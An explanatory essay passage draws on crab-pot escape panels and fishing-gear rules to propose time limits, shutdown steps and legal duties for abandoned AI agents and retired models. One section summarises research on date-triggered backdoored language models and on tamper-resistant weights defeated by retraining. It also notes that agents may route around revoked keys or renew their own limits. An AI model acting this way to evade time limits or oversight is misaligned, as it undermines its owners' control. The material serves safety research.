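Hosts are in the best position to report losses, because they see failed payments, closed accounts and unopened warnings. They could fill in most of the form automatically. But while an agent's bills are still being paid, its host earns money from it and has little reason to check whether anyone is watching it.

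## Gear and agents built to stop by themselves

Registers and loss reports help only if somebody notices that a pot or an agent is lost, while gear that stops by itself works even if nobody notices. Nets and traps once stopped by themselves without any rule requiring it, because hemp and cotton rot in seawater. In the 1960s fishers switched to synthetic fibres, which are stronger and less visible but, according to *Influence of knot strength on the mechanical performance of a biodegradable gillnet*, persist in the sea after the gear is lost. Regulators have since tried to reintroduce a part that rots.

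### Escape panels

An escape panel is a hole in a pot, held closed by cotton cord or a plate of degradable plastic. The crew replaces the cord when it wears. If the crew loses the pot, bacteria eat through the cord and the hole opens. Animals can then leave, so the pot stops catching them, though its frame may lie on the seabed for years.

Alaska requires crab pots to have an opening at least 18 inches (46 cm) long, laced with untreated cotton twine of no more than 30 threads. The rule is meant to keep lost pots from holding crabs for more than 30 days, as Gaeuman (2011) explains in *Biodegradable Twine Report to the Alaska Board of Fisheries*. Florida has required a degradable device in its spiny lobster fishery since 1982, according to Araya-Schmidt and Queirolo (2019) in *Breaking strength evaluation of biodegradable twines to reduce ghost fishing*. Norway's snow crab fishery began in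 2012 but had no such rule until 2024, as Cerbule, Larsen and Rijkure (2025) report in *Pot losses and associated implications in Barents sea snow crab fishery*.

Whether a panel works depends on small details. In *Biodegradable Cull Ring Panels Decreases Lethality of Lost and Abandoned Blue Crab*, Stanhope, Havens and colleagues recommend two holes, each as large as the entrance so that anything that got in can get out, on opposite walls in case the pot rolls onto its side. According to NOAA Fisheries (2022), tying the door shut with cotton isn't enough to comply with the US rule for groundfish pots.

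### How long the cord lasts

For *Escape Cord Degradation Rates in Port Townsend, WA* (Redekopp, Fisher and colleagues, 2006), researchers hung crab pots from a pier in Washington State from May to September. They tied eight kinds of cord in three ways, with three samples of each, and tugged every loop lightly once a week.

| Cord | Days until it broke |
|---|---|
| Hemp, two thicknesses | 30 to 64 |
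| Sisal | 44 to 57 |
| Jute | 64 to 78 |
| Cotton, 40-count | 57 to 71 |
| Cotton, 80-count | 78 to 106 |
| Cotton, 120-count | 92 to 117 |
| Cotton and polyester blend | None broke in four months |

All of these except the blend were legal in Washington, where most crabbers used the thickest cotton. That cord breaks slowly, given that a healthy crab in a pen grows lethargic after about three weeks, but it still helps a good deal. Using death rates from a Canadian study of simulated lost pots, Redekopp and colleagues estimated that a lost pot kills one to three crabs before cotton cord gives way, fewer than one with hemp, and about nine in the first year with no escape cord.

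The same material can last for very different times in different places. The target in Barbados was a fastener that would open after three to five weeks, and hemp opened there in 22 to 26 days (Selliah, Oxenford and Parker, *Selecting biodegradable fasteners and testing the effects of escape panels*, 1999). In Southeast Alaska, researchers sewed degradable panels into pots, but the panels never degraded because the water was too cold. The researchers later tried degradable hinges, and the first ones failed almost immediately, according to KCAW's *Researchers look to reduce ghost fishing in Alaska* (2019).

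Thickness is also a poor guide to how long a twine will last. In a Chilean laboratory, Araya-Schmidt and Queirolo soaked nine twines for 56 days and extrapolated their loss of strength. They predicted that twisted cotton would fail after 68 days at 2.5 mm, 234 days at 3.3 mm and 75 days at 5 mm. In *Utvikling av et miljø- og ressursvennlig teinefiske etter snøkrabbe*, a Norwegian report on snow crab pots, Humborstad, Løkkeborg and colleagues (2023) found that twines sold as 3 mm and 4 mm were nearly identical. They also fitted cotton twine to 60 pots on a working boat in each of two seasons. No twines broke in 118 days the first year, and one broke in 156 days the second.

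Those twines had lost 70% to 84% of their strength, so they would probably have opened a lost pot eventually. But the thickest, at 5 mm, could still hold about 33 kg after five months, and Norway's 2024 rule allows twine up to 5 mm thick. An inspector can easily check a thickness limit, but nobody can tell from the limit when the pot will open.

### Cords that break too soon

If the cord breaks while a pot is still in use, it lets the catch out. Redekopp and colleagues estimated that a crabber could lose at most 40 crabs this way, worth $144 at the time.

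Alaska's golden king crab fishery had a long argument about this. After a reform in 2005, crews began leaving their pots down for longer, and the average time between hauls rose from 8 days to 24 by the 2009/10 season. They complained that the legal twine was breaking and asked for thicker twine. Observers then compared the legal 30-thread twine with 96-thread twine on 120 pots from five boats, and Gaeuman fitted this model:

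log(p / (1 − p)) = −1.87 + 0.058(T − 30) − 2.85I

Here p is the chance that the twine breaks when the crew hauls the pot, T is the number of days the pot has spent in the water, and I is 1 for the thicker twine and 0 for the legal one. At 30 days the chance is 13% for the legal twine and under 1% for the thicker twine. At 60 days the model gives 47% for the legal twine and 5% for the thicker twine.

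The sample is small and uneven. On one string of pots, all ten legal twines broke at a single haul after 26 days in the water, while all ten on another string from the same boat survived 41 days.

Broken twine lost much less of the catch in ordinary fishing than the complaints suggest. Observers found it on 1.5% of pots hauled within 30 days, excluding one fishery with odd data. Those pots held 11.6 legal crabs on average, compared with 25.9 in the others, so the expected loss is 1.5% × (25.9 − 11.6) / 25.9, or about 0.8% of the catch. Crews can keep the loss that low by hauling within a month and fitting new twine each time, whereas thicker twine would leave lost pots fishing for longer.

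A timed release can also open too early on gear in use and too late on lost gear. *A Preliminary Study of Timed Release Mechanisms for Lobster Traps* (Blott) describes a 1974 test in Massachusetts of escape doors latched with wool. In 81 days, eight of the ten latches broke on pots that the crew kept hauling, but none of the ten broke on pots left on the bottom to stand in for lost ones. The drag of the water on the door during hauling had broken the wool.

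A panel developed in Virginia is supposed to last longer on a crab pot in use than on a lost one. It is made of a plastic that marine bacteria eat, and the Virginia Institute of Marine Science's *Polyhydroxyalkanoate (PHA) biodegradable escape panel (biopanel) for crab, lobster, and fish traps* explains that sunlight slows the bacteria each time a crew hauls the pot. It supports this with two studies from the 1980s of marine bacteria in sunlight, but no comparison of panels on hauled and lost pots, and the researchers share in revenue from the design. The evidence on catch is stronger. For *Use of Fully Biodegradable Panels to Reduce Derelict Pot Threats*, Bilkovic, Havens and colleagues (2012) had commercial crabbers fish pots with and without the panel at five places in Chesapeake Bay from March to November, and found no loss of legal catch.

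### Pots that stay shut

The best evidence from real lost pots comes from Washington, where divers raised 211 of them in February 2018. Natural Resources Consultants' *Port Gardner & Mukilteo 2018 Derelict Fishing Gear Removal Project* (2018) reports that 182 had legal cord, which had rotted through on 115. The 75 pots that could still fish held 290 Dungeness crabs, nearly four each, while the 136 that could not fish held 54, or about two for every five pots.

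Of the 75 pots still fishing, 56 had legal cord that had not rotted yet and 17 had no legal cord. On the other two, the cord was gone but rubber bands still held the lid down. In surveys of the main study area since 2004, an average of 80% of recovered commercial pots and 89% of recovered recreational pots had legal cord. Some of the crabbers who used illegal cord probably meant to comply. Redekopp and colleagues suggest that crabbers buy synthetic cord thinking it is natural, and note that the usual test is to light the end and see whether it burns or melts.

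Crabs can also stay trapped in pots fitted with legal cord. Barnacles and sponges can hold a door in place after its fastening has gone. The Virginia Institute of Marine Science's *Biodegradable Escape Panels* describes a panel that avoids this problem because the whole panel dissolves. NOAA's *Crab Pot Escapement Study Underway in Washington* estimates that up to 30,000 crabs a year die in Puget Sound in pots that are hard to leave even after the cord has rotted. *Ghost Fishing in the Southeast Alaska Commercial Dungeness Crab Fishery* (Maselko, Bishop and Murphy, 2013) found that lost pots could fish for at least seven years, and questioned whether the fishery's escape mechanism was effective.

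### Gillnets that break down

A gillnet has no door, so the netting itself has to degrade. In *Effect of mechanical properties of monofilament twines on the catch efficiency*, Grimaldo, Herrmann and colleagues (2020) tested biodegradable polyester nets on a commercial boat in northern Norway. Such nets had caught less than nylon ones in earlier Norwegian trials, and researchers had attributed this mostly to their thread, which is 11% to 16% weaker than nylon of the same thickness. The team therefore added a net with thicker thread, alternated biodegradable and nylon nets along each string, and counted the fish from 21 hauls.

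| Biodegradable net | Cod, as a share of the nylon catch | Saithe, as a share of the nylon catch |
|---|---|---|
| Same thickness as the nylon (0.55 mm) | 62% (95% range 51 to 74) | 83% (71 to 95) |
| Thicker thread (0.60 mm) | 55% (35 to 74) | 84% (66 to 105) |

The thicker thread did not help. Grimaldo and colleagues suspect the material's stiffness and elasticity matter more than its strength. They also cite South Korean trials in 13 fisheries, where biodegradable gear sometimes caught about as much as conventional gear, so the problem may not be universal.

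The drop in catch is too large for a Norwegian cod fisher to accept. A boat that caught 62% as much per net would need 1.6 times as many nets to land the same amount of fish. If it also lost 1.6 times as many nets, the switch would reduce ghost fishing only if each lost net did less than 62% of the damage of a nylon one. That seems likely for a net that breaks down, but the fisher would have to set the extra nets on every trip.

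Escape panels are easier to accept because they weaken a part of the trap that doesn't do the catching. This is also a reason to put an agent's time limit in its permissions instead of making the agent itself less capable.

### Time limits for agents

Anyone who supplies an agent's credentials, computing or model can attach a time limit to it.

| Limit | Who enforces it | What happens when it runs out | Cost of a false stop | How automatic renewal defeats it |
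|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expiring credential | The service that issued the key | The service refuses the agent's requests | Work halts until someone issues a new key | A script fetches a new key on schedule |
| Spending limit | The bank or payment service | Payments fail, but the agent can still post and send email | A needed order is refused | The allowance resets each week or the balance tops itself up |
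| Sign of life from the deployer | The host, or a separate service that can cut the agent off | The agent stops altogether | Everything stops because the deployer was ill or on holiday | A script, or the agent itself, answers the prompt |

The agent should not enforce any of these limits itself, because a fault or an intruder could then remove the limit too. An on-chain agent may have no host to enforce them, but its deployer could keep the agent's money in a blockchain contract that releases a fixed sum each month, and only after the deployer signs again with their own key.

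A spending limit doesn't reliably stop an agent unless it caps total spending. The pump manufacturer's forgotten agent, which ordered $4,000 of seals every Monday, would never have exceeded a limit of $4,000 a week. A total budget of $50,000 would have stopped it after twelve orders.

False stops can cause large outages. In December 2018 an expired certificate in software from the equipment maker Ericsson left millions of customers of the British network O2 without mobile data for most of a day. Engineers respond to such failures by automating renewal. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues the certificates browsers use to check websites, chose a 90-day life for them partly to encourage automation. Automated renewal suits certificates, which are meant to show that someone controls a site's address. But it also means that a valid certificate doesn't show that the site's owner is alive, because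 a dead person's server can keep renewing its certificate for as long as it runs.

An agent that handles its owner's routine email could defeat the check by accident, by pressing a "keep running" button in an email from the host. The host should ask through a channel the agent can't use, such as a fingerprint scan on the owner's phone. It could also show the owner the purpose line from the agent's register entry and last month's spending, and ask whether the job still needs doing. People will still approve without reading, particularly if they have forty agents. Blott found that some fishermen regarded even a panel repair every six months as an irritating chore.

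Following the example of the Virginia panel, the host could restart the clock whenever the owner does something that shows real attention, such as changing the agent's instructions or correcting one of its orders. An active owner would then rarely see a renewal request. A key that expires after a set number of uses would have the same fault as Blott's wool latches, because a busy, well-supervised agent would use it up sooner than a forgotten one that ran once a month, which could keep going for years.

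### A 90-day renewal

Suppose the pump manufacturer's supplier issues keys that last 90 days and only the named owner can renew them. If the buyer renews her agent's key on the afternoon she leaves, the agent can keep ordering for another 90 days. That period includes at most 13 Mondays, so the agent can spend up to $52,000. If she leaves at a random point between renewals, the key will last another 45 days on average, long enough for six or seven orders.

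The true maximum is usually longer, because other allowances add to it:

longest run = renewal period + grace period + life of the last access token

With a 14-day grace period and a token that lasts one day, the total is 105 days, or 15 orders worth $60,000. If the supplier adds each new period to the end of the old one, renewing 30 days early raises the total to 135 days. If the agent can use its key to create other keys that never expire, there is no maximum.

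In the original story, the firm needed the seals for three months after the buyer left, then wasted $48,000 on more. A key renewed on her last day would have expired just as the waste began. If she had last renewed it 60 days before leaving, the orders would have stopped a month after she left, while the factory still needed seals. That false stop would have been fairly useful, because someone would have asked where the seals were and found the agent.

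A rough formula for the yearly cost helps in choosing the period:

C = (365 / R)(qF + c) + LhR / 2

R is the renewal period in days. A present owner misses a renewal with probability q, which causes a stop costing F, and each renewal takes time worth c. L is the yearly chance that the agent loses its owner, and h is the damage an orphaned agent does per day. With invented values of q = 1%, F = $5,000, c = $5, L = 2% and h = $571 ($4,000 wasted per week), the yearly cost is $841 for a 30-day period, $677 for 60 days, $737 for 90 days and $2,141 for a year. The choice between one month and three hardly matters here, but a yearly renewal costs about three times as much. For an agent that can do little damage, h is close to zero and a long period is better.

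Time limits also reduce the number of abandoned agents running at any time. In the earlier model, raising the yearly failure rate from 0.2 to 1 cuts that number from 1,000 to 200, which is one year's losses. A 90-day limit cuts it further, to about 25 (200 × 45 / 365), if abandoned agents last 45 days on average.

That assumes every agent has the limit. If only 80% did, like the commercial crab pots in Washington, the other 20% would add 40 orphans a year with the old failure rate and build up a stock of 200, while the agents with a limit would add about 20 to that stock. Ten out of eleven orphaned agents would then have no time limit, so finding those would do far more good than shortening the limit for the rest.

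### Why a downloaded model can't keep time

Cotton cord rots wherever a pot ends up because the bacteria are already in the sea. An expired key fails because the service rejects it. A model running offline has no outside service to stop it, and its file contains no clock. If the program that runs the model checks the date, the user can reset the computer's clock or delete the check.

Researchers have trained models to behave differently depending on the date. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Safety training often failed to remove this behaviour. A developer could use the same method to make a model refuse to work after 2030, but whoever runs the model writes the prompt and can enter an earlier year. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (2024), Price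 and colleagues trained models to react to news headlines from after their training data ended, so no one had to state the date. Ordinary safety training removed this behaviour more easily than the behaviour in *Sleeper Agents*.

Other researchers have tried to make weights resist retraining. In *Self-Destructing Models* (2023), Henderson and colleagues trained a small language model to be hard to adapt for identifying people's gender but still able to classify their professions. Tamirisa and colleagues applied a similar idea to larger models in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). Qi and colleagues then showed, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), that modest changes to the retraining procedure could break such protections. Even if the protections held, they would restrict what people can adapt a model to do but not how long they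 can use it.

A developer can enforce an end date by encrypting the weights and having a server release the key only to approved machines. The model would no longer be open-weight in the usual sense. If the developer went bankrupt and the server shut down, every copy would stop at once, including those in products that were still maintained.

### People who depend on the system

A fisher who loses crabs because a pot opens early could have replaced the cord, but when an AI product stops, the loss may fall on someone who had no way to renew it. In December 2024, Embodied told families that it was closing and that Moxie, its $800 companion robot for children, would stop working because it relied on the company's servers. Parents had to explain this to children who thought of the robot as a friend. A patient whose medication reminders stop may miss doses before anyone notices.

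This is a good argument against sudden, complete stops, but a weaker one against time limits in general. A medical assistant that nobody maintains may keep giving advice that doctors have since withdrawn. Even without a time limit, it will eventually stop when a payment fails or its host retires the model, and the patient may get no warning. A known expiry date at least lets the host warn users as well as the owner, who may be dead.

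The stop can also be partial. An open escape panel leaves the pot intact, and a fisher who finds it can tie on new cord. Similarly, an expired agent could lose its power to spend money or write to strangers but keep its records and tell users whom to contact. A medication reminder could continue with the last schedule a clinician approved, refuse to change any dose, and alert the clinic. A companion that only talks to its user can do little damage to anyone else, but stopping it by mistake could distress the user, so it should have a long renewal period and several warnings.

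Partial stops don't suit every product. If an agent adjusts a patient's insulin through the day, both stopping it and leaving it unsupervised could be dangerous. Before the first patient used it, its maker would need to arrange for someone else to take over supervision later.

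## Duties to shut down or hand over

A time limit stops an agent after its owner has gone, but it is better for the owner to shut the agent down in an orderly way before leaving, or hand it to someone who will look after it. A law can require this, and fishers have had similar duties for years.

### Lost nets and worn-out nets

Unlike MARPOL, the EU's 2009 fisheries control regulation requires the master of a fishing vessel to try to retrieve accidentally lost gear as soon as possible. The vessel must carry equipment for this, which can be as simple as a grapnel, a set of hooks that the crew drags along the seabed to catch a rope. If the authorities later retrieve gear that the master never reported lost, they can charge the master for the work.

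A crew has the best chance of recovering a lost net soon after losing it, when they know best where it is. But an inspector in port can only check whether a boat has a grapnel, not how long its crew searched. The 2009 rule also let countries exempt boats under 12 metres that stayed in coastal waters or never spent more than a day at sea from carrying the equipment. Most EU fishing boats are under 12 metres.

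A 2019 EU directive on port waste removes the disposal charge that makes dumping worn-out nets attractive. Every ship that calls at a port pays a fee whether or not it lands any waste, and the port can't charge extra for garbage, including old nets, unless the ship brings more than its waste storage can hold. The same applies to litter that fishers haul up by accident.

Suppose a port used to charge €300 (an invented figure) to take an old net. A skipper who dumped the net at sea saved €300. If the port instead collects the money from every boat through its normal fee, dumping saves no money. The crew still has to carry a heavy, wet net home and find somewhere on the quay to leave it. A flat fee also gives boats less reason to limit their waste, so the directive lets ports charge less to ships that can show they produce less.

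There is little evidence that the fee reduces dumping. When the European Commission proposed the directive in 2018, it estimated that ships failed to deliver between 7% and 34% of the garbage they should have brought to EU ports. A moderate improvement would be hard to detect within a range that wide. Baltic ports had used a similar system for years, but the EU's previous directive left fishing boats out of its fee rules, so much of the earlier experience comes from ferries and cargo ships. A rise in the number of nets landed wouldn't show that dumping had fallen either, because some might be old nets that crews had stored in sheds to avoid the charge.

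Deployers don't need an equivalent of the port fee to encourage them to shut agents down, since switching one off already saves money. But keeping an agent's logs costs money after the agent has stopped earning any. A host could copy the port fee by including a few years of log storage in its normal price, so that a deployer saves nothing by deleting the logs.

The grapnel, a hook used to recover lost gear, is the more useful model for the rest. Before an agent starts work, its deployer should have what they need to stop it, including a list of its credentials and a second person who can cancel them.

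### An agent's shutdown, step by step

In IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent*, Guy Bourgault of the technology firm Concentrix recommends first reviewing the agent's last 60 days of activity to learn who uses it and what else would stop working. The review should go back further if necessary, to cover at least one full cycle of the agent's slowest job. For the pump manufacturer's ordering agent, a planned shutdown could then go as follows:

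1. Stop the triggers. An administrator turns off the Monday schedule and any webhook or email rule that can start the agent, then lets a run already in progress finish.
2. Revoke the agent's own credentials. Deleting the supplier's key from the agent's settings leaves any other copy working, so the administrator has to cancel the key on the supplier's site.
3. End delegated access. This covers tokens that people gave the agent through their own logins, and settings that make one system trust another's tokens.
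4. Settle open transactions. An employee uses their own login to cancel or accept the seals that the agent ordered but the supplier hasn't delivered.
5. Keep the logs. The firm stores a record of what the agent did, along with its instructions, in a place that doesn't close with the agent's account.
6. Tell those affected. The supplier learns that no more automatic orders will come, and the warehouse learns that it has to order any seals it still needs.

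The administrator should disable an agent's triggers before cancelling its keys, because an agent that starts up and finds its key rejected may leave a job half done or look for another way to finish it. In an emergency, such as when the agent is spending money it shouldn't, the administrator should cancel the keys at once and deal with any half-finished order afterwards. *AGENTOPS03-BP01 Define an agent lifecycle with clear SME ownership, testing, and governance*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends both an emergency switch and a separate procedure for planned retirement.

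The second step is much easier if each agent has its own key, as Shanti Greene of AnswerRocket advises in IT Brew's article. If five agents share one key, cancelling it stops all five, so an administrator who wants to stop only one may not cancel it for fear of breaking the other four. The third step is easy to miss. Will Pocknell of Insight gives the example of Google's cloud service being set to accept tokens from Entra, Microsoft's login system. If an administrator deletes the agent but leaves that setting in place, someone else may be able to use it to gain access.

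IT Brew's experts differ on what to keep. Bourgault would deactivate an agent without fully removing it and archive its instructions so that the firm can restore it quickly. Pocknell describes cleaning up everything associated with the agent, almost as if it had never existed. Both aims are reasonable when applied to different things. The firm should remove the agent's access completely and keep the record of its actions, except for personal data that the law requires it to delete. A complete copy with working keys, kept in case somebody wants it back, is still a dormant agent. If the firm wants to keep that option, it should set an end date for it.

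People who depend on an agent also need advance notice of its retirement. AWS has a "deprecated" stage for this, in which an agent still runs but nobody may connect anything new to it. After the shutdown, any program that still calls the agent should get an error message with a contact address, because silence could look like a temporary fault. The last check is to try the old key and see whether anything happens the following Monday.

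AWS recommends automating these steps, naming an owner responsible for each agent's eventual retirement, and reviewing agents every quarter to find any that should be retired. It presents all of this as advice to customers rather than as a condition for running an agent on its computers, though a host is well placed to impose one.

### What a shutdown leaves behind

Even a perfect shutdown doesn't undo what a system did. Frimpong sorts the residue left in an institution, or "AI debris", into six kinds and gives a question for detecting each. The paper illustrates the six kinds with two cases, one of which provides much more evidence than the other.

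| Kind of residue | Question | Amazon's hiring tool | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Do outsiders still distrust the institution, whether or not it harmed them? | No evidence | The cabinet resigned in January 2021 |
| Accountability | Can the institution name who is responsible for repairing the harm? | No evidence | In 2021, fewer than half of recognised victims had received payments |
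| Capability | Could staff do the job competently without the system? | Suggested, no evidence | No evidence |
| Data | Do current records still contain the system's classifications? | No evidence | No evidence |
| Procedural | Does the way of working still assume the system's outputs? | Suggested, no evidence | No evidence |
| Equity | Are particular people still bearing harm that nobody has put right? | Suggested, no evidence | Officials had wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud |

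Between 2014 and 2017 Amazon developed an experimental program that rated job applicants from one to five stars. It had learned from ten years of hiring decisions, mostly in favour of men, and marked down CVs that contained the word "women's". Recruiters looked at its scores but did not rely on them alone, and a reduced version stayed in limited use into 2018. Frimpong acknowledges that no public evidence shows how the tool affected Amazon's hiring after that. The paper treats this lack of evidence as a sign of how little anyone records once a system has gone. That may be true, but the lack of evidence is equally consistent with the tool having had no lasting effect.

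The Dutch case is much better documented. From 2013 to 2019 the tax authority used a self-learning program to flag possibly fraudulent benefit claims, which counted dual nationality as a risk factor. Many of the accused families had to repay tens of thousands of euros. Some went bankrupt, and youth-protection services removed children from their homes in more than 1,600 instances. This is strong evidence that harm can continue long after an institution switches a system off.

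The case is weaker evidence about what the program itself left behind. Officials interpreted the law so harshly that a small error could cost a family its whole allowance, which would have ruined people however the authority chose whom to check. Slow payments also don't meet Frimpong's own test for accountability residue, which is whether anyone can name the responsible party, because a government can know who has to pay and still pay late. The case therefore supports the equity category well and the legitimacy category fairly well. The data, capability and procedural categories are plausible but rest on mechanisms described in other research, such as the loss of skill among people who hand their work to machines.

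The pump manufacturer illustrates all three categories. After the agent stops, the spreadsheet still shows a stock of seals that nobody has counted for months (data). The accounts department still pays any invoice that matches an order, without checking that anyone wanted the goods (procedural). The buyer has left, and nobody else knows how to judge when to reorder (capability).

Frimpong's remedy is a thirteen-step protocol, numbered 0 to 12. An organisation first records why it is withdrawing the system, freezes a copy of the system's outputs and decisions, and writes down what the system was for and how people actually used it (0 to 2). It then reviews incidents and near misses (3) and checks for lasting effects on data, procedures, skills, trust and fairness (4 to 7). Next, it gives people a way to challenge past decisions and names an officer responsible for the remaining risk (8 and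 9). Finally, it makes the repairs, tells the public and stores the lessons (10 to 12). Each step requires evidence an auditor could inspect, such as a signed decision or a comparison of procedures before and after the system.

The protocol has no step for cancelling credentials, so it would follow or accompany the technical shutdown rather than replace it. It also involves far too much work for an agent that orders seals, but most of the steps seem worthwhile for a system that decides who gets a benefit or a loan.

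Frimpong doubts that many organisations would adopt the protocol voluntarily, because they would have to record the evidence most likely to be used against them, while competitors who stay silent avoid that risk. Skippers have the same reason not to report lost gear. The paper proposes that large buyers and regulators require the protocol, and that organisations that report honestly be protected, as they are in aviation incident reporting. Without that protection, the organisations with the least to hide would be the most likely to use the protocol.

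### The law in December 2026

Some existing and future rules cover the end of a product's life, though legislators wrote none of them with orphaned agents in mind.

| Duty | Whom it binds | Applies from | If the company ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaks the rules | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Nobody inherits the duty, but authorities can turn to surviving distributors and deployers |
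| AI Act: keep technical documents for ten years | The same providers | The same dates | Each EU country must make rules for this case |
| Cyber Resilience Act: fix security flaws, usually for at least five years | Manufacturers of connected hardware and software | 11 December 2027 | The duty ends in practice |
| Cyber Resilience Act: report flaws that attackers are exploiting | The same manufacturers, and some open-source bodies | 11 September 2026 | The duty ends in practice |
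| Cyber Resilience Act: warn users and authorities of a closure | Manufacturers, then importers and distributors | 11 December 2027 | Importers and distributors remain bound |
| NIST framework: have a procedure for decommissioning | Nobody, since it is voluntary | Published in 2023 | Nobody has to follow the procedure |

Under the EU's AI Act, a provider is the company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. High-risk systems include those for listed uses, such as hiring, and the safety parts of certain regulated products. If a provider has reason to think a high-risk system it supplied breaks the Act, the European Commission's *Article 20* requires the provider to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system and inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers. Withdrawal stops further supply, while recall also covers systems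 that customers already have. The article doesn't require a provider to withdraw a system merely because the provider has lost interest in it.

The Act's rule on records does cover bankruptcy. A provider must keep its technical documents available to the authorities for ten years after releasing the system, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 18* shows that each of the 27 member states must decide how they stay available if the provider goes bankrupt or closes before then. The minimum for a system's activity logs is only six months, according to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on providers*. A person who discovers after a year that a system wrongly rejected them might therefore find no record of what it did in their case, even though the documents describing how it worked are still available.

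None of these duties applies yet. Most were due in August 2026, but an EU amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. National authorities will then be able to order a withdrawal or recall, according to the law firm CMS. If the provider no longer exists, an authority could address the order to a distributor or deployer, who may be able to switch the system off but probably can't repair it.

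Privately run agents mostly fall outside these duties. The Act's duties on deployers don't cover people who use AI for purely personal purposes, according to the text reproduced by ETO, a Georgetown University research project. The rules for general-purpose models have been enforceable since 2 August 2026. They require developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce serious risks, but they set no minimum period of support.

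The EU's Cyber Resilience Act comes closer to addressing abandonment. It covers hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. Its text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, requires manufacturers to deal with security flaws for as long as they expect people to use the product, and for at least five years unless its expected life is shorter. Buyers must be able to see the month and year when support ends. Where technically feasible, the product must display a notice to users when that date arrives. It must also come with instructions for secure decommissioning, including how to remove the user's data.

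A manufacturer that is about to close, and so can't meet its obligations, has to warn the authorities and, as far as possible, its users. A failing company may not manage this, so the Act also requires importers and distributors who learn that the manufacturer has ceased operations to inform the authorities and, as far as possible, users. This is sensible because the duty falls on businesses that still exist, but they only have to pass on the news, and nobody has to take over the fixes.

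NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* notes that the duty to report exploited flaws began on 11 September 2026 and that the rest of the Act applies from 11 December 2027. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* says the reporting duty continues after support ends and covers products sold before the duty began. A manufacturer that stopped maintaining an agent program years ago would still have to report an attack on the program if it learned of one.

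Most of the other duties cover products already on the market in December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. This is reasonable for a maintained product, which will probably change eventually, but an abandoned product may never change and so can stay exempt for as long as people use it. The AI Act has a similar exemption for older high-risk systems.

The Cyber Resilience Act also generally leaves out software that people use only over the internet, unless a product depends on it. A company that sells an agent program for customers to install would probably have to support it, while one that runs the same agent on its own servers might not. The Act would cover a talking toy such as Moxie, along with the servers it needs. A company in Embodied's position that sold a robot in the EU after December 2027 would have to warn families before closing, but the servers could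 still shut down.

In the United States, the closest general standard is the voluntary risk management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Under one of its items, organisations should have procedures for phasing out AI systems safely, without creating new risks, but each organisation decides what those procedures contain. Frimpong regards the framework as almost mandatory in regulated industries because auditors and regulators refer to it. A large bank may therefore follow it, but a small firm with one ordering agent does not face that pressure.

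### When a developer retires a hosted model

Developers retire hosted models because running old ones takes up computers that newer models could use. They usually announce a date in advance. Anthropic, for example, has promised customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, on the day it launched a successor. So many users objected that OpenAI brought the model back for paying customers within days.

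A notice period helps only if somebody reads the notice, which is unlikely if the agent's owner has left. A developer could instead add a warning to the model's answers, but an agent that runs once a quarter might not receive it. If their runs are evenly spaced, about a third of such agents would not run during a 60-day notice period.

A better signal is a short planned outage. Before GitHub stopped accepting passwords from programs in 2021, it refused them for a few hours on announced days, so people who had missed the emails would notice the failure while they still had time to change. A developer could do the same with an old model. Owners of maintained agents would complain or switch, and agents nobody asked about would be good candidates for a check.

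When hosts retire a model, some can move customers to a newer one automatically. This suits a maintained product because its users see no interruption and its engineers can deal with any changes. For an orphaned agent, returning an error is safer because it stops the agent. Hosts could offer automatic upgrades only to deployers who have recently confirmed that they still look after their agents.

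A developer can retire a model without destroying it. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it had publicly released, with few exceptions, for at least as long as the company exists. An old model could then be studied for faults or brought back, but products that rely on it wouldn't keep working in the meantime. The promise also gives no protection if Anthropic closes. To keep a model available after its developer closes, a second organisation, such as a national library or archive, would need a copy of the weights and the right to use them.

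### What the developer of an open-weight model can still owe

A developer can't recall or repair other people's copies, but three lesser duties take little enough effort and money that even a developer losing interest or running out of funds could meet them.

A developer could post an end-of-support notice on the model's page, stating when it will stop answering questions and issuing new versions, in a form that both people and programs can read. Model-sharing sites could then show the notice on the pages of derived models, at least where uploaders had named the parent model. Similarly, the Cyber Resilience Act allows manufacturers to keep public archives of old software versions if they clearly tell users about the risks of unsupported software.

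A security contact would give researchers somewhere to report flaws. It shouldn't be one employee's email address, because the employee may leave. It also shouldn't depend on a web domain that the company will stop paying for, since a stranger could buy the domain and receive every report of an unpublished flaw. A mailbox run by the model-sharing site or an open-source foundation would last longer.

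The most useful duty would be to offer the model to a new maintainer before leaving, but a handover can also do harm. In 2018 the author of event-stream, a widely used free software package, had lost interest in it and gave control to a volunteer who offered to help. The new maintainer added code that tried to steal bitcoin from users of one wallet app. A transfer should therefore be public, with a waiting period in which users can object. The original files should stay available with their hashes, so people can tell the original model from the new maintainer's version.

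The Cyber Resilience Act sets lighter duties for "open-source software stewards", organisations that support free software intended for commercial use without selling it themselves. Stewards must have a security policy, cooperate with authorities and, where they take part in development, report flaws that attackers are exploiting. cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026) reports that the Commission has explained when these lighter duties apply, although its guidance isn't binding. Similar duties would suit open-weight models, because a full five-year duty of repair could deter a small laboratory from publishing at all, and would do little if the laboratory had closed.

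### When the owner is dead or dissolved

All these duties need someone to carry them out. Hu and Fangting ask what a rule would look like if that person had died, and answer with ERC-42424, a fictional standard set in 2035. They see three options for an on-chain agent without an owner: ending it, setting it free, or having someone inherit it. They consider the first impossible on a blockchain and the second irresponsible, so the standard requires every agent to have a human owner and a named heir.

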